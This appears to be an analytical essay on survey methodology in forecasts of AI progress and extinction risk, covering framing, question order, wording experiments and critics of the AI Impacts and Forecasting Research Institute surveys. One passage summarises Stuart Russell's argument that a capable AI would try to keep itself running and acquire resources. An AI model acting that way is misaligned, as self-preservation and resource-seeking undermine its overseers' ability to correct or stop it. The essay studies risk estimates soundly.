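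Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the report, replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. More scenarios would have made a long survey longer, and other LEAP questions allowed for much less progress. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that panelists would have favored the slow scenario more heavily if they had found it so ambitious. Bouchard answered that the results of one version can't show whether another would have produced different results, and cited the gap between HLMI and FAOL as an example few would have predicted. Bouchard is right about the limits of a single version, which is why researchers run split-ballot experiments. Murphy agreed that framing matters, but thought it reasonable to dispute whether tasks and occupations are equivalent.

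The software part of the slow scenario now looks modest. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models could complete software tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. METR's tasks have checkable answers, unlike many freelance jobs, but 27 hours is far above the scenario's eight. This weakens the claim that the scenario was too ambitious, though the lack of a slower option may still have affected panelists in 2025.

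Another objection was that panelists had to say which scenario would *best match* reality, so the figure for "slow" also covers any world with less progress than the slow scenario describes. Murphy agreed that the report should have said this.

More seriously, the question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it otherwise. The expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, but the most likely share is 10%. The panelist could reasonably give either number, but readers want to know the panelist's probability of rapid progress, which is 20%.

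No measurement in 2030 will show which scenario came true. Murphy defended asking about the panel's future choice because it gives the institute an outcome it can use to score forecasts and reward accuracy. However, the question was easy to misread. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, had thought it asked for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes, and he concluded that it was probably too confusing to be useful.

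By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The new description matches the question, but readers can't tell from it how many panelists answered a different question.

A later survey, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), asked more clearly for the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice. It also showed respondents the average answers from the earlier LEAP survey, including 22% for rapid progress, which could have influenced the results. The median economist gave the rapid scenario 10%. LEAP panelists answered a shortened version of the survey in February 2026, and the median economist among them gave it 20%. The paper suggests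 that differences in the samples or the timing could explain this, so the comparison can't show how much the scenarios' wording matters.

Murphy said in November 2025 that LEAP included tests of framing and that the Forecasting Research Institute would share more about them. Its reports on the two survey waves from April to June 2026 give no results from such tests. In the later report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists instead had to assume a scenario and forecast what would follow. The median expert expected reported US cybercrime losses of $46 billion in 2031 after slow progress and $70 billion after rapid progress. The missing option matters less here because panelists don't have to say which scenario is likely. But the $46 billion forecast still assumes the progress described in the slow scenario, so we can't infer from it what they would expect if AI had stopped improving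 in 2025.

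## Do risk questions get different answers when they follow capability questions?

The ESPAI results can't directly show whether capability questions change the answers to risk questions, because respondents always get the capability questions first. They begin by estimating when human-level AI will arrive. About a third then get a question about an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster. In 2023, about half also rated eleven possible harms from AI. Everyone then has to assume that human-level AI will exist one day and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A separate question about extinction comes near the end.

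The earlier questions could raise people's answers about risk. Respondents who have just imagined machines that outperform people at everything are likely to think of those machines when asked about danger, while others might think of chatbots. The earlier questions could also lower the answers. After rating deepfakes and economic inequality, respondents may find extinction far-fetched by comparison, or feel that they have already registered their concern.

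The earlier questions could instead improve the answers by making clear which kind of AI the risk questions are about. People's probabilities that "AI" will cause a disaster are hard to compare if one person is thinking of today's systems and another of machines that can do every job. If the earlier questions do clarify this, a difference in answers between the two orders wouldn't show that ESPAI's order is the biased one.

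A proper test would give a random half of respondents the risk questions first. ESPAI randomizes a great deal, but apparently not the order of these topics. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace wrote in 2025 to answer criticism of the surveys, describes a series of stages, with a randomly chosen question at each. ESPAI therefore gives no direct evidence of the size or direction of the order effect.

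### What the 2023 data could still show

The random choices at each stage allow some indirect tests. About two thirds of respondents gave dates for HLMI and the rest for FAOL, which they put decades later. If picturing very capable machines makes people more worried, the HLMI group might give higher risk answers. The date format might also matter, because people in the fixed-probabilities group had just worked with 10%, 50% and 90%, which could raise the probabilities they gave later.

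The list of harms comes closest to testing whether risk questions influence answers to other risk questions. Grace describes the list as everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, but it also includes engineered viruses and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals. It could therefore push later answers in either direction.

Half of the respondents also read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, apparently before they reached the extinction question. Russell argues that a capable AI will try to keep itself running and acquire resources to succeed at its task, and that people, like King Midas, will get exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. The other half seem to have answered a question about AI safety research instead. Comparing the extinction answers from the two groups would show whether reading one worrying argument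 raises AI researchers' estimates.

These tests would be fairly sensitive. The extinction answers average about 17%, with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, so a comparison with some 1,300 people in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.5 points. Grace and colleagues have made the anonymized data public, so anyone could run the tests. Their paper compares risk answers by region, seniority, type of employer and previous thought about the subject, but not by which questions respondents had already seen.

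However, none of these comparisons has a group that skipped the capability questions. They could show whether it matters *which* capability question people get, but not how people would answer if they got none.

The average probability that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. If researchers had become less worried, their answers to the extinction question at the end should also have fallen, but the average for its main wording was 15.7% in 2022 (from only 149 people) and 16.2% in 2023. Between the two surveys, AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions and added new ones about a wider range of risks, so the list of harms is worth checking first as a possible cause of the drop.

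Perhaps thinking about milder harms first made people put less weight on the worst outcome. If so, the fall should appear only in the half who saw the list. But the list is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If the other half had still averaged 14%, those who saw the list would have had to average about 4%. The median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the fall was mostly among people with higher estimates.

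The 2023 answers also conflict with each other. The same respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes an average probability of 9% and later gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment an average of 14% to 19%, depending on the wording. The first figure should normally be higher, because extinction is only one example of an extremely bad outcome and the first question was conditional on HLMI existing. Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent", which is fair for the medians but not for the averages.

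The answer format could explain this. In the first question, anyone who puts 30% on disaster has only 70% left for the other four outcomes, while the later question has a single box. Or the questions in between could have made people more worried. Comparing respondents who read Russell's argument with those who didn't would help separate these explanations.

The 5% figure may also partly reflect ESPAI's own questionnaire or sample. Grace and colleagues mention a 2019 survey by another team that asked researchers from the same two conferences as the early ESPAI surveys about the same five outcomes, and its median for "extremely bad" was 2%. But the surveys differed in so many other ways that the difference can't be attributed to question order.

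### Three ways to ask about extinction

The evidence on wording is better, because AI Impacts did randomize it. In 2023 each respondent got one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Average | Share giving 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
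| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The 100-year version got somewhat lower answers than the version without a time limit, as it should. The version about losing control got higher answers than the version without a time limit, but it should also have got lower ones, because it leaves out every other way that AI could destroy humanity, such as terrorists using it to design a virus.

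The medians exaggerate the difference between the two wordings. People answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as more than half of them say 10% or more. That share was 47% with one wording and 51% with the other. The averages measure the effect better. They differ by 3.2 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2022 survey found a similar difference between the same two wordings, 15.7% against 20.5%, in much smaller groups.

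One likely reason is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a detailed event to be more probable than a broader event that includes it. However, the loss-of-control question is also ambiguous. Some respondents may have taken it to mean "*if* humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?", which would make a high answer coherent. Either way, a few words raised the average by about a fifth, and there is no obvious reason a page of earlier questions about powerful AI couldn't raise it as much.

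Another randomized wording test in the same survey found no significant effect. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, after defining it with four examples, including work on making machine learning easier for humans to interpret. Half of the respondents also saw a fifth example, reducing bias in AI models, which might have made safety research more attractive to people who care about present harms and doubt the distant ones. The two groups' answers were almost identical (*p* = .564), and with 1,329 people the test would probably have detected any effect larger than about a sixth of a standard deviation.

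Adding a fifth example to a definition that already has four is a small change, so this result doesn't show that researchers are immune to wording. It probably also matters that respondents only had to choose among five options from "much less" to "much more", and that many will have had an opinion already, whereas for extinction they had to produce a number.

### 5% or 1 in 15 million?

A 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect. Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed college-educated members of the public. When people gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller. Bouchard cited the study in the dispute about LEAP, and Grace and colleagues cite it for a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude in estimates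 of existential risk from AI.

The second version both replaced percentages with odds and added examples, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike. Neither version is neutral. Percentages make tiny probabilities awkward to write because anything below 1% needs a decimal point. The lightning example suggests that sensible answers are very small, because anyone who thinks extinction is less likely than a fatal lightning strike has to answer below 1 in 300,000. The result shows that many people had no stable estimate, but it doesn't show which answer was closer to what they believed.

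An employee of the institute, commenting personally on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought the effect was probably smaller for experts, because most of them already had considered views, and for superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction), because they are more used to working with probabilities. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The superforecasters' figure is about one-thirteenth of 5%, but tens of thousands of times higher than 1 in 15 million.

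Grace thinks the effect is unlikely to be a big problem for ESPAI. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant tiny probabilities. As far as Grace knew in 2025, nobody else had found such an effect, and even if it proved common, the answers given after the examples might not be more reliable.

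The last of these points is the strongest. The argument about whole numbers is weaker, because the typical member of the public in the institute's study gave 5% in one format and a tiny figure in the other, which is the jump Grace finds hard to imagine. Connacher Murphy replied to Bouchard that this is a problem with measuring very low probabilities, separate from framing effects in general. That may be true, but it doesn't help ESPAI much unless we already know that researchers' real estimates aren't very low.

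Grace also argues that, if the effect is real and lasting, people who think about AI risk for longer should come across other rare events and lower their estimates. ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9% for extinction, compared with 5% among those who had thought little. This is slight evidence against the idea that reflection lowers estimates, but worried people probably think about the subject more, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge.

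(Their appendix also contains a more dramatic comparison, which is best ignored. It has 71% of those who had thought a lot giving "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. The next table puts the median at 5% for people who had thought more. If both tables describe the same group, one of them must be wrong.)

### The critics and the survey team

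Critics have mostly objected to the subject of the questions and the choice of respondents, and have said little about order. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several researchers AI Impacts invited to take the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI could cause it, and that some questions make respondents assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts.

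The assumption doesn't seem to produce the 5%. It appears in the question about long-run outcomes but not in the extinction questions, where the answers are at least as high. Still, all respondents have imagined human-level AI for several questions by the time they reach the end, so the assumption could still be affecting their answers. Dietterich's objection then becomes a claim about question order, and ESPAI provides no evidence for or against it.

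Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, complaining that the survey invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen or what the AI involved could do. Leaving out the mechanism probably didn't inflate the answers, since respondents gave higher ones when the question included a mechanism. The vagueness is still a problem because, as Grace concedes, nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction and how much is for permanent disempowerment or something else. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind, and Grace suspects that extinction accounts for only a small part. A headline that gives AI "a 5% chance of wiping out humanity" therefore overstates what the respondents said.

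Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to accept. She was right, since researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. But this made little difference to the results, because 59% of the highly cited researchers who did respond gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Mitchell also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, so the survey can't show how researchers at those conferences would have answered.

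Another complaint was that organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, have funded AI Impacts. Grace replies that such work has been easy to fund, so there is little reason to please anyone. Grace also told Scientific American that researchers' views on existential risk deserve at least one survey, without excluding other concerns.

Grace responds in most detail to the charge that worried people were more likely to answer. The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page. Even if the least worried 5% had all dropped out, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, adding them back would leave the median at 5%. The median was also 5% among people who had hardly ever thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human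 machines, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about extinction.

This is a good response to concerns about selection bias, at least among people who started the survey. It doesn't rule out an order effect, which would influence those who finished. That effect should be strongest among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, because they are less likely to have settled views.
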